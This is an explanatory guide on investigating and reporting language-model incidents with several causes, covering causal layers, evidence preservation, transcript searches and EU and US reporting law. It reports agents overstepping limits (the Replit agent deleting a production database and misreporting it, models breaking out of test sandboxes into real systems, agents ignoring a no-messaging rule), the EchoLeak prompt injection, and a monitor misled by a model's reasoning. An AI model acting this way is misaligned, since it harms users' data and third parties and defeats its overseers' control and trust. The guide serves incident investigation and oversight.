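# Reporting and investigating language model incidents that have several causes

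## What counts as an incident and why it may have several causes

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a given text. Companies build these models into chatbots, coding assistants and agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages or making payments. When one of these products causes harm, somebody has to find out what happened, decide whom to tell, and make changes to keep it from happening again. Aviation, health care and heavy industry have formal systems for this work. The practice is still new for language models, and investigators often find that several conditions combined to cause the harm, some of them controlled by different companies.

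### Incidents and near misses

Many definitions in the field build on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's physical or mental health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes misuse, intentional or not. "Series of events" covers small incidents that add up to a serious one.

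The words "directly or indirectly" allow for several causes. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's reporting form, which lists the possible links between an AI system and a harm. The system is directly involved if it was the main reason for the harm, if it played a secondary part, or if it failed to respond to something it should have handled. It is indirectly involved if people relied on it too much or misused it, if a developer, operator or user made a mistake, or if it worked as intended but broke the law. A reporter may tick more than one link, and often should. In one of the form's examples, a diagnostic tool suggests a wrong treatment and a physician accepts it. The form lists this under overreliance, but "direct cause" also fits because the tool's suggestion was wrong.

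A near miss is an event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. Perset and Aranda class near misses as "AI hazards", a term that also covers standing conditions in a system's design, training or operating context. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts "near harm" events as incidents. Laws such as the EU AI Act attach duties to a narrower class of serious incidents. Counts from two sources may therefore not be comparable. Sidhu and colleagues also treat it as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which matters a lot when one model gives the same bad answer to thousands of people.

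### Triggers, contributing factors and root causes

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live production database of a customer, SaaStr, during a code freeze, when the agent was not supposed to change anything without permission. Nobody had attacked the agent. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, its standing instructions were to change nothing, its task appeared to require altering the database, and it held credentials for the production system.

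Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline. In their version, a user reports a broken search function in a demo application whose tests share a database with the live site. If an agent runs the tests to check its repair, it wipes 1,206 production records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. In a control that differed only in giving the tests a temporary database, the records survived all 15 sessions.

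The trigger is the event that started the harmful sequence, in this case running the tests. The safety glossary of NASA (2018) defines a cause as both necessary and sufficient for the outcome, and a contributing factor as a condition whose removal would not, on its own, have prevented it. The shared database fits neither definition. Removing it prevented the harm, so it was more than a contributing factor in NASA's sense, but about half of the sessions that had it ended well, so it was not sufficient either. Hardly any condition is sufficient when a system's behaviour varies from run to run. For language models, it is more useful to define a contributing factor as any condition that made the incident more likely or worse, whether or not it was enough by itself.

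A root cause is one that investigators claim will, if removed, prevent the incident from recurring. It usually lies further back in the chain of causes than the technical failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, takes aviation as its model because investigators there look beyond the failed part to maintenance schedules, training and communication. It also warns against accepting "the chatbot hallucinated" as a full explanation, since the cause could be poisoned training data, a hostile prompt or a flawed system prompt, and each needs a different remedy.

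How far back to trace the causes of an incident is partly a choice. In the Replit incident, an investigator could stop at the shared database, the decision to give an agent production credentials, or the lack of a confirmation step. Wang and colleagues needed one label per incident for their catalogue, so they chose the cause closest to the agent's decision. When they had a second AI model relabel 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it picked the same root cause in 55. That agreement is fair, but in the other 17 the root cause depended on the labeller. An incident may have several root causes, or none that anyone can identify.

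### The layers of a deployed system

A developer trains the model, and a deployer offers or uses it in a product; one organisation may do both. Something can go wrong at several layers between the first training run and the user's screen. An invented case can illustrate all of them. A pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant on another company's model, and the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a painkiller is safe to take with her other medicines.

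Initial training gives the model its general knowledge and habits of language. False, outdated or unrepresentative text can distort what it learns at this stage. For example, if old forum posts about the painkiller far outnumber current leaflets in the training text, the model may favour advice that doctors have since withdrawn.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards users. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a score called the reward signal makes some responses more likely and others less likely. The scores often depend on human judgements, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that people may prefer answers that agree with them over correct ones. In the pharmacy case, raters liked short, confident replies, and the model stopped asking what else a customer takes.

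The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's messages. The chain's prompt tells the assistant to keep answers under sixty words and to mention the pharmacist only if the customer asks. A few words in a system prompt can strongly affect what a model says. Ezell and colleagues recount a real case from May 2025 in which a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to raise a South African political topic in unrelated conversations. However, models do not always follow their instructions. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a rule in the prompt forbade agents to message one another, but 39 of the 50 agents that lacked a key they needed posted on a shared message board anyway.

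The scaffolding is the software around the model that assembles its inputs, runs its tools and handles its outputs. The pharmacy's scaffolding should fetch the current leaflet for each medicine. That evening the lookup timed out, the software passed on an empty result with no error message, and the model answered from what it had learned in training. Failures of this sort are common in complex products. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorted 150 production incidents by where they arose: 38 in retrieval (fetching documents), 31 in the model's text generation, 29 in tools, 28 in orchestration (coordinating steps) and 24 in the connections between components. About four in five therefore arose outside text generation. However, the study included only systems with at least two interacting AI components, and a plain chatbot has fewer places where such faults can occur.

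The context is all the text available to the model when it produces a response, including earlier turns, stored memory and tool results. The pharmacy's stored memory contains a note from the spring that the customer takes no other medicines, but she has since started on a blood thinner. Text can also drop out of the context. Wang and colleagues list a personal assistant that shortened its context to save space, lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions but not make them, and deleted more than 200 emails.

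The user contributes too, often innocently. The customer wrote "my usual tablets" and did not name them.

The last part is the process the developer and deployer use to test, release and monitor a new version. The chain had tested the assistant on 200 questions from imaginary customers, none of whom had a stored note. After release, it monitored the complaint rate, which confident wrong answers hardly raise.

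These layers overlap. Ezell and colleagues separate system factors, which stay the same from one use to the next, from contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the available information. They concede that a reward signal could go under either heading, and they advise putting each factor under the heading that best helps identify a remedy.

### Why one cause is hard to isolate

The same input may fail on one run and pass on the next, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and the software normally draws one at random. An early draw can change the rest of the response. Across the 108 replications that Wang and colleagues built, agents based on five current models repeated the original error in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. In controls without the suspected hazard, the rate was 1% or less for every model. These are averages,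 and the rate for a single incident may be far higher or lower. One good answer on a rerun is therefore weak grounds for closing a case. If a failure occurs in 18% of runs, there is about a 55% chance (0.82³) that three reruns will all be clean, and about a 14% chance that ten will be. Even 15 clean runs are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate of about 20%.

Training also makes causes hard to locate, because it adjusts a very large number of numerical values together, and no one of them stands for "asks about other medicines". In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace a defect to a line of code. Microsoft writes on its security blog that the root cause "is not a line of code" and describes it as a probability distribution. The effect of a change in the model shows only in its behaviour. For example, Wang and colleagues reran some of the replications in which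 the five current models had done no harm, changing only the model, and older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of them. Changes can also combine. After its GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI suspected that adjustments that had each looked beneficial had together made the model sycophantic. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* accordingly tells responders to expect that they may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect.

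In the pharmacy case, no one party holds all the evidence. The developer has the training records and the reward signal, the chain has the system prompt and the complaints, a software supplier may have the stored notes, and only the customer knows what she meant by her usual tablets. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. Finding the cause is even harder for an outsider, because a fault in the model and a fault in its input can produce the same output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) considers a regulator with partial access, who can show on a stand-in model that the harmful behaviour is systematic but cannot independently tell whether it comes from the model or from the input. The paper rates the resulting finding as medium confidence.

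### Four questions that investigators confuse

Someone who asks why an incident happened may want to know what triggered it, what made it possible, what let it go unnoticed, or who is responsible. These questions usually have different answers, but a good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to all four.

The trigger is the easiest cause to find because it is near the end of the transcript, the stored record of the session. It is often an ordinary event that will happen again, such as a programmer running tests or a customer asking about painkillers. A fix that only blocks the trigger, for example by filtering that one question, won't prevent the same failure when the next customer asks about another medicine.

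Most contributing factors belong under the question of what made the event possible. At Replit, these were the shared database and the credentials; at the pharmacy, they were the empty lookup, the stale note and the lost habit of asking. A factor contributed if the harm would have been less likely, or less severe, without it. Investigators should not assume there was an attacker, since 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue had none.

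Detection failures need separate investigation because, even if they did not contribute to the first wrong answer, they can determine whether it reaches one customer or ten thousand. The system's own account is poor evidence of whether something went wrong. The Replit agent, for example, misreported what it had done. Automated monitors also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

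Responsibility depends on who had a duty, what they could have known and what they had the power to change, as well as on what caused the incident. The customer's vague wording helped cause the bad advice, but few would blame her. The developer's reward signal may have mattered more than anything the chain did, yet the chain may still be the one that owes its customers safe advice. It is wise to leave the question of responsibility until the causes are reasonably clear, since employees who expect blame have a reason to keep quiet about the untested release or the missing error message. Microsoft's guidance lists "psychologically safe escalation", meaning that staff can raise a problem without fearing for themselves, among the parts of ordinary incident response that carry over to AI unchanged.

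## Preserving the evidence and finding related cases

Much of the evidence about a language model incident disappears within hours or days unless somebody saves it. Temporary files vanish when a session ends, the next conversation may overwrite stored memory, and companies delete logs on a schedule. Responders need to copy these records before they settle on an explanation. They also need to check whether the same thing has happened elsewhere, because the first case found may be one of many.

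### The first hours and days

The first task is to stop the harm while preserving the evidence, which quick repairs can easily destroy. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined severe incidents in the Microsoft services that give customers access to models such as GPT-4. Engineers ended 15.2% of them with a rollback, which returns the software or its settings to an earlier version, and only 7.6% by correcting code. A rollback is often the right way to protect users, but investigators can rerun the faulty version afterwards only if someone has saved it.

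At the invented pharmacy chain, whose chat assistant wrongly called a painkiller safe, responders could switch off advice on medicines and copy the rest of the system as it stands. They should first copy whatever will change soonest, including the customer's stored memory, the state of each tool (for example, whether the leaflet lookup is still timing out) and the exact text that the scaffolding sent to the model. They can't rely on the conversation on the customer's screen for that text, because it leaves out the system prompt, the stored note and the empty lookup result. They also need the full inputs and outputs of any filter, search tool or second model that handled the request.

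The file should include the exact version of the model, since a product name may refer to a different model next week. It should also include the system prompt, the scaffolding code and the sampling settings, which control how each next piece of text is randomly chosen. The temperature sets how strongly the choice favours likely pieces, and the seed is the starting number for the random sequence. Even with the same seed, a rerun on different hardware may give a different response.

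Over the following days, responders can collect records that change more slowly. Sidhu and colleagues recommend a timestamped log of model updates, further training, changes to safety filters and tool access, and release approvals. They also advise keeping user reports and news coverage, and noting when signs of harm appeared, grew and stopped. Other companies may hold some of this evidence, so on the first day the pharmacy chain should write to the model's developer and to the supplier that stores the notes, name the sessions and dates, and ask them to suspend deletion.

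The copies need protection too. Sidhu and colleagues call for storage that makes unauthorised changes detectable, limits access by role and records who opened what. A simple way to detect changes is to compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and store the hash separately. An agent's own notes, status messages and written reasoning may be unreliable, so responders should check them against logs that the agent could not edit.

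Finally, the file should record observations separately from explanations. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, and explained that the models had believed these systems were part of the exercise. Six weeks later, after experiments on the transcripts, it conceded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that this explanation was too strong a claim because it rested only on what the models had written, although the record of what they wrote remained accurate.

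### What each record can reveal

Ezell and colleagues match each kind of record to the kinds of cause it can help identify. They add cognitive errors to the system and contextual factors described earlier. These are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly, and the term doesn't assume that a model thinks like a person. They also separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep to give investigators on request. The table summarizes both parts of their scheme.

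| Record | Causes it can help to identify | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full text |
| User prompts; outside information such as web pages | Contextual | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full text |
| Logs of scaffolding components | System | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Every input and output |
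| Written reasoning, responses and actions; log metadata | System, contextual and cognitive | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full text, with times and identifiers for session, model and component |
| Documentation, change logs and artifacts such as code | System | Links to public documents | Full documents, a change log for each version, the code |
| Version, temperature and seed; access to the model | System, contextual and cognitive, mainly through reconstruction | Exact version and non-sensitive settings | The same version and running environment, under secure access |
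| Tool information | Contextual | Name, version, permitted actions, access requirements | Calls made, data returned, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Each record can point to the kinds of cause listed in the second column, but it may not prove them. The pharmacy's transcript contains the wrong answer, which almost any cause could have produced. The scaffolding log would show the empty lookup, and the change log would show the date the sixty-word limit was introduced. If the wrong answers began before that date, the limit cannot have started them, though it may have made them more frequent.

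Activity logs omit some facts about tools. For example, Ezell and colleagues note that a web-browsing agent's snapshots may not show whether the user accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. The user may be the only one who knows which permissions the agent had or which software was on the machine, so the developer has to ask. Public documentation changes, so the report should link to an archived copy from the time of the incident.

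The scheme omits evidence about the condition of the hardware and about the organisation, both of which can matter. Chen and colleagues traced 27.2% of the severe incidents they studied to infrastructure, and they note that faulty processors can make a model produce gibberish, which an investigator might easily blame on training. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve changes to safeguards, operating procedures and oversight. At the pharmacy, these would include the 200 test questions and the decision to release.

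### EchoLeak: what the public record leaves open

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. In 2025 researchers showed that an email containing hidden instructions could lead Copilot to disclose confidential data without any action by the user. They reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues use the case to test how much an outsider can learn about causes from public information, and they find only a partial answer in each of their categories.

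One system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding stopped neither the malicious email coming in nor the confidential data going out. Its design is not public, so an outsider cannot tell whether a filter was missing, checked the wrong place, or worked but was designed to stop a different kind of attack. The contextual factor was an attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The public accounts do not establish which features of such an email made the attack succeed, so it is hard to say how many other emails would have worked.

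The cognitive error may be that the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or that it distinguished them and complied anyway. The disclosure would look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Engineers might address the first error by marking more clearly which text comes from the user. That would do little for the second, which would require training the model to refuse.

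To narrow these possibilities, Ezell and colleagues would ask for the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning. The reasoning alone might not be enough. They would also ask for the documentation and change logs of Copilot's defences, including the repair. Without those, nobody outside Microsoft can judge whether the repair removed the weakness or only blocked one form of the attack.

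### How incidents come to light

Someone has to notice an incident before anyone preserves the evidence. As mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues found that people reported 38.3% of generative AI cloud incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Monitors for the generative AI services also raised more false alarms, with 11.0% of the incidents they reported being false, compared with 3.8% for the other services. This is partly because the services and their monitoring were immature. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service.

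These figures come from one company and cover June 2020 to February 2024, so they are weak evidence about monitors in late 2026. They also mostly concern outages. In the smaller set of severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, only 14.5% involved bad outputs, and the rest were slow or failing services and failed deployments. A monitor can measure a delay far more easily than recognise wrong advice, and users often reported the bad outputs. The share of incidents reported by people may well be higher than 38.3% for harmful answers. The 38.3% is also not the rate at which monitors miss incidents, because the data contain no incidents that both monitors and people overlooked.

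Reports from people take more work to handle. At Microsoft, 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people reported had to move from one team to another, compared with about 9% of those that monitors raised. A complaint form that attaches the session identifier lets staff go straight to the right logs. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI's feedback form allows this.

Detection also depends on settings that few people think about until an incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging of dangerous requests, so anyone who later wanted to find those requests had to search the raw transcripts. There can be good reasons to turn off blocking during testing, but they seldom apply to logging, so it is safer to control the two separately.

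### Searching for related cases

Anthropic's two searches in 2026 are a useful example because the company published their size, method and one of their failures. The incidents occurred in exercises in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. No monitor had flagged the incidents, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

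Anthropic began its first search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. The search covered 141,006 runs, and by the next day it had turned up three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, so routine sampling was unlikely to catch them.

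The search still missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search quickly, and the search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company discovered the omission in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Reading the collected transcripts more carefully would not have revealed the incident, because it was not in them. Before starting such a search, an investigator should check the list of transcripts against an independent count, such as billing records or the logs of the machines that ran the tests.

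Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of subordinate agents and many evaluations unrelated to security. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

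Each step could still have missed relevant transcripts. The collection included many, but not necessarily all, of the non-security evaluations, and it could not include any transcripts that had been deleted. The first stage would miss a transcript in which a tool reached the internet but recorded only "upload complete". It would also miss harm that involved no internet access, such as deleting a local database.

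The second stage depended on a model's judgement, which the text under review can distort. Anthropic tested a different monitor on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But in another of the incidents, the same monitor would probably have caught the harm only because the model had described it in its reasoning, so it is safer to review each transcript both with and without the reasoning.

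Finding the four known incidents again is encouraging but weak evidence that the search was thorough. A method that detects only 47% of such cases would still find all four about one time in twenty, and the people who designed the search knew what those four looked like. If someone read a random sample of 3,000 discarded transcripts and found nothing, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as 0.1%, which is about 470,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside. A better check is to plant a few dozen altered or invented cases of different kinds and count how many get through each stage.

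The result also depends on how severe a case has to be to count. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further behaviour with minimal real-world effects, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a fee or access token. This is consistent with the September result, which concerned cases of similar or worse severity. Anyone who reports a search should therefore state the severity threshold along with the count.

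A deployer with far fewer transcripts faces the same choices. Suppose the pharmacy chain has 40,000 conversations about medicines on file. A search for the painkiller's name finds 900. A search of the scaffolding logs for empty lookups finds 1,300, of which only 30 concern the painkiller. The first search, based on the trigger, would miss the other 1,270 conversations in which the assistant answered without a leaflet. The second, based on one contributing factor, would miss wrong answers that came from a stale note. The chain should run both, then search for conversations in which the assistant called a medicine safe without asking what else the customer takes.

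### Retention and privacy

All of this depends on keeping logs, but there are good reasons to delete them. Conversations with a chatbot may contain medical details, passwords or business secrets, so a large archive of them could do harm if someone stole or misused it. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting as little personal data as possible can leave too little to trace an incident, and that complete tracing can increase the risk to privacy. They advise organisations to have a lawful basis for collecting monitoring data, to use it only to detect and document incidents, and to record where it goes and how long they keep it.

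Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Such terms change, and individual contracts may override them, so responders need the terms that applied on the day of the incident. The longer period starts only after a person or system flags a conversation, so the records of incidents that monitors miss disappear first. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January but was not discovered until August. It occurred in a test rather than a customer's conversation, but a 30-day limit would have erased the transcript months before anyone looked for it.

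Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that a company can extend when an investigation needs it. They would also allow longer storage from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. This partly solves the problem of undetected incidents, but it means keeping some of the most sensitive conversations longest. A deployer can reduce the privacy risk by encrypting these conversations and requiring two people to approve access.

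Zero-retention contracts are harder to reconcile with investigation. Under these agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic offered to approved customers in 2025, the developer does not store the customer's data unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, and propose strict eligibility rules to reduce the risk of misuse. But the agreement binds the developer, and the deployer may still be able to keep its own logs. A deployer should decide which records it will keep before signing. Versions, settings, timestamps and error codes contain little personal information and would be enough to show, for example, that a lookup had failed.

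Redaction allows more people to see a transcript, but removing names may not hide a person's identity. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. A rare combination of medicines, together with a branch and a date, could identify the pharmacy's customer. Redaction can also hide the cause of the incident. If the chain blacks out every medicine, nobody reading the redacted transcript can see that the painkiller was dangerous with a blood thinner. Consistent labels such as "painkiller A" and "blood thinner B" preserve that relationship, and the unredacted original stays under restricted access for investigators who need it.

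## Deciding whether an incident must be reported, to whom and how soon

Some legal deadlines for reporting an AI incident are as short as 24 hours, so a company may have to report before it knows the cause. Whether it must report depends on who trained the model, what the product does and how serious the harm is. As of December 2026, two sets of European Union rules and two American state laws matter most for language models. Other laws, such as those on medical devices and personal data, may require separate reports.

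### The duties in December 2026

The EU AI Act places its reporting duties on "providers". The provider of an AI system is the company that puts it into service under its own name. The pharmacy chain is therefore the provider of its chat assistant, and the developer is the provider of the model.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
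|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Developer of a frontier model | Developer of a frontier model |
| To whom | National market surveillance authority; for some systems, the EU's AI Office | AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services | New York State |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of the model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | As in California |
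| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Near misses | No | Not reportable, but they feed into risk assessment | Only under the deception trigger | As in California |
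| Causes | A likely causal link, then an investigation | The chain of events first, a root cause analysis later | Brief summary | Brief summary |
| Status | Applies, but to few systems yet | In force | In force | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* has applied since 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists it as in force. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define them. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. An authority would probably struggle to enforce Article 73 before it can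 establish that a system is high-risk. Under Regulation 2026/1744, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own model will generally report to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

Article 55 currently matters more for language models. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's template for these reports. After the first report, the developer sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report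 on the hijacked German wiki*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds. Two involve death or bodily injury, either after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical values it has learned) or after the developer loses control of the model. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The last, which doesn't require any harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in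 a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul announced a 72-hour reporting deadline when she signed it in December 2025. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Illinois has also adopted the definition, and that these state laws require little more in a report than the date and a short summary.

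### Shared causes and divided evidence

A company may have to report an incident even if its AI was not the only cause. The EU definition of a serious incident covers an event or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link" or, after a death, as soon as it suspects one. A provider therefore can't delay its report until it knows how much each factor contributed. The Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 also defines malfunctions broadly. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, they include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised many terms in the definition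 of a serious incident as vague.

California's law also allows for shared causes, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one to which a model would "materially contribute". The deception trigger is harder to apply to an incident with unclear causes. The developer has to judge whether the model deceived it, whether a test was designed to elicit the deception, and whether the event shows a greater risk. Arnold and Llerena object that the developer often can't answer these questions without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt.

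When evidence is divided between companies, the date each one learned of the incident matters. The 15 days under Article 73 run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. Suppose a hospital learns on 1 March that an AI triage system has contributed to an injury, but tells the system's provider only on 10 March. The provider may have six days left. The AI Act will require deployers to inform the provider immediately, but this rule has been postponed. Until it applies, the provider can write the duty into its contract, for example by requiring the hospital to pass on any report of injury within 24 hours, with the session identifiers.

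In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, each held only part of the evidence about an attack. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events over five days but, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*, could not tell which model was responsible. OpenAI could identify its own models, but HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports that the company learned of the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. Hugging Face therefore could not have known which developer's reporting duties applied, and OpenAI did not know it had anything to report until that disclosure.

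Even with all the facts, lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report. Arnold and Llerena think the state laws arguably did not require a report, because nobody was injured and it is doubtful that the incident met the deception trigger. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable under EU law, and OpenAI did inform the AI Office. But TNW notes that Article 55 applies to models on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased research model. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems.

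### One incident under each regime

The pharmacy case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the chain is in the EU and the developer is a Californian company that has signed the code. Its model is large enough to fall under every regime. The customer takes the painkiller with her blood thinner and spends four days in hospital with internal bleeding. The model's reward signal, the chain's sixty-word limit, the empty leaflet lookup and the stale note all contributed. The table gives the likely answers for this case and four variations.

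| What happened | Chain, under Article 73 | Developer, under the code | Developer, under SB 53 or RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer spends four days in hospital | No | Yes, within 15 days | No |
| She dies | No | Yes, within 10 days | No |
| A pharmacist notices the error and stops her | No | No report, but relevant to risk assessment | No |
| 600 customers get mild stomach pain from similar advice | No | Probably not | No |
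| The model deceives the developer to avoid monitoring; no one is hurt | No | Unclear | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Whether the chain must report the injury, and under which rules, depends on how the law classifies its assistant. General advice about medicines is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. If the assistant counted as a medical device, it could become high-risk in August 2028, but Article 73 limits AI Act reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, so the chain would report the injury under the medical device rules. A system that triages emergency patients is on the list, so from December 2027 the same injury would require a report within 15 days.

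Under the code, the developer should report the injury because its model gave the answer and the harm was serious. The chain's faulty lookup does not excuse the developer from reporting, since an indirect link between the model and the injury is enough. The developer will probably learn of the injury only if the chain reports it to them.

The American laws do not cover even the death, because the developer hasn't lost control of the model and the harm is far below the catastrophic threshold. But they are stricter than the EU rules about some events that harm no one. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, many of them to one another. OpenAI sent the Commission a report, although in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds it hard to see which part of the EU definition the event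 met.

### A stress test of escalation criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether a set of written criteria would pick out the incidents that need attention. Their criteria are for deciding when an incident needs an international response, but they raise the same problems as national reporting rules. The eight criteria, applied in order, are:

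1. whether AI was a causal factor;
2. whether the incident falls under an exclusion, such as military use;
3. whether it calls for immediate escalation, for example because a model's weights have been stolen;
4. whether it shares a root cause with recent incidents;
5. how serious the harm is, and of what kind;
6. whether it is spreading across borders;
7. whether it has done irreversible damage with effects in other countries;
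8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and the other three were excluded. One of these was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which AI's involvement was unconfirmed. Another, the reported use of AI to choose military targets in Gaza, fell under the military exclusion. In the third, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues treated the AI as a missed chance of detection, not a cause. This case would be treated differently under the OECD's reporting form, which includes a system's failure to respond among the possible links to harm.

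The ricin case shows that if the first criterion is whether AI was a cause, an incident with several causes may be dropped before those causes are known. Article 73's test of reasonable likelihood is safer because it allows for uncertainty.

The researchers would not have escalated two other incidents if they had assessed each harm separately. In the first, Grok users created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour at the peak. In the second, OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Most of the individual images and conversations would fall below the severity threshold, so the researchers needed the fourth criterion to group them. Even when grouped, neither incident reached the required level 4 in any category of harm on the published severity scale. Both scored level 3 in several categories,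 and the scale has no way to combine those scores. The researchers therefore escalated both incidents partly on their own judgement that the overall harm was severe.

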